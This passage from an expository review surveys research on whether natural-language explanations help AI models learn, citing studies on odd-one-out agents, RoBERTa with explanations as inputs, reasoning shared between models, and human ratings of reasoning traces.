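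This result supports the information version of the claim. The reward left open which of the three properties agents should choose by, and explanations could direct them to any of the three. A wrong explanation would therefore have steered the agents almost as effectively as a right one. If the designer had wanted agents to choose by shape but the explanations mentioned texture, the agents would have picked the wrong object at least 86% of the time. Lampinen and colleagues didn't compare the explanations with a few training episodes that separated the properties, which might have resolved the ambiguity as well.

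These explanations served as an auxiliary loss for image-based agents. In the cube experiments, the auxiliary loss had also helped most when agents learned from images.

Lampinen and colleagues also checked whether uninformative explanations would work, using the ordinary odd-one-out task and a harder one. In the harder task, the agent can change an object's colour, shape or texture and has to find out by experiment which property currently earns the reward. With explanations, agents solved the hardest version 90.5% of the time, compared with 24.6% without. The controls gave these results:

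- Explanations drawn at random from all possible ones had no benefit in either task.
- Explanations that were true of the objects in the room but unrelated to what the agent had just done led to slower learning in the ordinary task and none in the harder one.
- Predicting the pixels of the image, which contain far more information, was neither sufficient for learning the ordinary task nor necessary when agents had explanations.

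The results with random explanations and with pixels are both evidence against the regularization version, as were Just and colleagues' results with shuffled rationales. But these controls tested how well the agents learned a task, not how they generalized after confounded training.

The experiments provide less evidence about human abstractions. The agents began with no knowledge of English, so to them "uniquely" and "striped" were arbitrary symbols that accompanied certain situations. Lampinen and colleagues expect other targets could work too if they highlight the same features of the task. Explanations also made no difference when only the easy properties, colour and position, could matter.

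### Explanations that a model can't use

A learner may be unable to use even a correct and complete explanation. In *When Can Models Learn From Explanations?*, Hase and Bansal (2021) studied this with RoBERTa, a 2019 language model, on an artificial task. Each input is a list of numbers, and the model has to decide, for example, whether the list contains more 80s than 40s. The first number is a code that determines two pairs of numbers, and the second number determines which pair to count. The explanation gives the code and both pairs.

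The model learned to look up explanations from similar training examples and read them together with the new input. With 5,000 training examples, this raised accuracy by about 37 points, to more than 98%. Without explanations, accuracy reached only 87% even with 50,000 examples. Few studies of explanations compare them with extra labels, and here the explanations helped much more. But they stated the hidden rule outright, and each one applied to ten training examples.

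Hase and Bansal then made the two pairs agree in every training example, so that counting either gave the right answer. In the test, the pairs agreed only half the time. The model was about 75% accurate, although it always received the right explanation. It probably answered yes whenever counting either pair gave yes, which would produce that score.

Naming only the pair of numbers that mattered didn't help either, even when the pairs had not been confounded in training. A person would read those two numbers as an instruction to count them, but they were added to the end of a list of numbers, and the model had not been trained to treat them differently from the rest.

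The two studies used explanations differently, which may explain why this result seems to conflict with the experiments on colour, shape and texture. Lampinen's agents had to predict the explanation, which forced them to represent the property it named, whereas RoBERTa received the explanation as input and could misuse it. Lampinen and colleagues also found that explanations didn't help as inputs. Hase and Bansal chose to use them as inputs because earlier language studies had found no gains from using them as targets.

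They also tried their method on three existing datasets with explanations from people. The change in accuracy ranged from −0.35 to +0.63 points and was never statistically significant. In one of the datasets, doubling the examples from 5,000 to 10,000, without explanations, added 1.28 points. Two had only about 200 explanations each, but the third, e-SNLI, had 549,367. All the tests used data from the same source as the training data, so they could have missed a benefit under distribution shift.

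Hase and Bansal expected better language models to need explanations less, because they know more, but also to understand them better. The question was still open in 2025, when *Learning from Sufficient Rationales* described the findings on learning from human rationales as mixed, with gains in some studies and effects that depended on the task and model in others.

### Explanations that people like

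Researchers can also measure an explanation's effect on another model without training. In *Do Explanations Generalize Across Large Reasoning Models?*, Pal, Bau and Singh (2026) gave one model's written reasoning to other models in place of their own. They used five open models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters, and had another model remove any sentence that stated the answer.

On 100 medical calculations, sharing reasoning raised the rate at which models gave the same answer from 25% to as much as 66%, but the models sometimes agreed on wrong answers. The 20-billion-parameter model was right 45% of the time with no written reasoning, but only 24% of the time with reasoning from the smallest model. After one small model was trained on medical calculations with reinforcement learning, its reasoning led other models to agree 39% of the time instead of 11%, but their average accuracy stayed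 at about 30%.

Pal and colleagues then asked 15 researchers in computer science or healthcare to rate reasoning from four sources, two single models and two combinations of models. Sources whose reasoning produced more agreement also got higher ratings, and agreement correlated with the ratings more strongly than accuracy did. But a correlation across only four sources is weak evidence. Accuracy also varied too little to predict the ratings well, since models averaged between 38% and 40% whichever source's reasoning they received.

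Participants rated the most-liked source about 1.6 points clearer than the least-liked one on a five-point scale, yet other models reached almost the same accuracy using either. The participants often lacked the medical knowledge to use the reasoning themselves, so they may have judged the writing more than its content.

Bhambri, Biswas and Kambhampati (2025), in *Interpretable Traces, Unexpected Outcomes*, found a larger gap when they trained models on the explanations. The models answered questions such as where else someone had worked while holding a given job. The researchers trained four language models on correct answers paired with one of four kinds of reasoning, and had 25 people rate each kind. DeepSeek R1, a large reasoning model, generated the raw reasoning.

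| Reasoning used in training | "Helped me understand why" (out of 5) | Mental demand (out of 5) | Accuracy of the trained models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw reasoning from R1 | 3.31 | 4.65 | Highest for three of the four |
| Summary of R1's reasoning | 4.53 | 2.87 | In between |
| Explanation based on R1's reasoning | 4.29 | 2.92 | In between |
| Short, correct steps from a program | 4.86 | 2.31 | Lowest overall |

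Training on the reasoning that people found hardest to follow usually produced the best model, and training on the reasoning they found clearest produced the worst. Obscurity may not be the reason, because R1's reasoning was also much longer and came from a stronger model, while the program's steps only named the type of question and the relevant fact. In the judge experiments by Liu and colleagues, longer reasoning from a stronger model also worked better.

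A second comparison kept the format of the short steps the same and changed only whether they were correct.

| Model and test | No steps | Correct steps | Incorrect steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B, overlapping events | 60.3 | 52.9 | 63.9 |
| Llama-3.2-1B, overlapping events | 44.7 | 39.6 | 45.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, overlapping events | 82.9 | 82.0 | 79.3 |
| Qwen3-1.7B, web searches | 3.4 | 26.3 | 20.3 |
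| Llama-3.2-1B, web searches | 33.4 | 33.7 | 28.9 |
| Qwen3-1.7B, short stories | 97.9 | 94.4 | 95.2 |
| Llama-3.2-1B, short stories | 96.5 | 94.4 | 86.2 |

Correct steps beat incorrect ones in four of the seven rows, but beat having no steps in only two. One of those gains was 0.3 points, and the other started from a suspiciously low 3.4%. So steps that were correct and easy to read rarely helped these models, which could mostly learn the task from the answers alone. Again, all the tests used questions like those in training.

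Even for human readers, an appealing explanation isn't always useful. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) asked people to predict a model's answer to a follow-up question. The explanations helped when they stated a criterion the model also applied, but could distract people when they were persuasive without indicating what the model would do.

Readers' ratings mostly measure how easy an explanation is to follow. An explanation helps a learner if it contains something the labels leave open and the learner can use it. "Because it is striped" would score poorly as an account of anyone's thinking, but it resolved an ambiguity that the reward could not. A developer choosing between two sets of annotators' reasons would therefore learn little from which set reads better. They would learn more by training a reward model on each set and testing both models on preferences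 where the likely spurious features no longer match the right answer.
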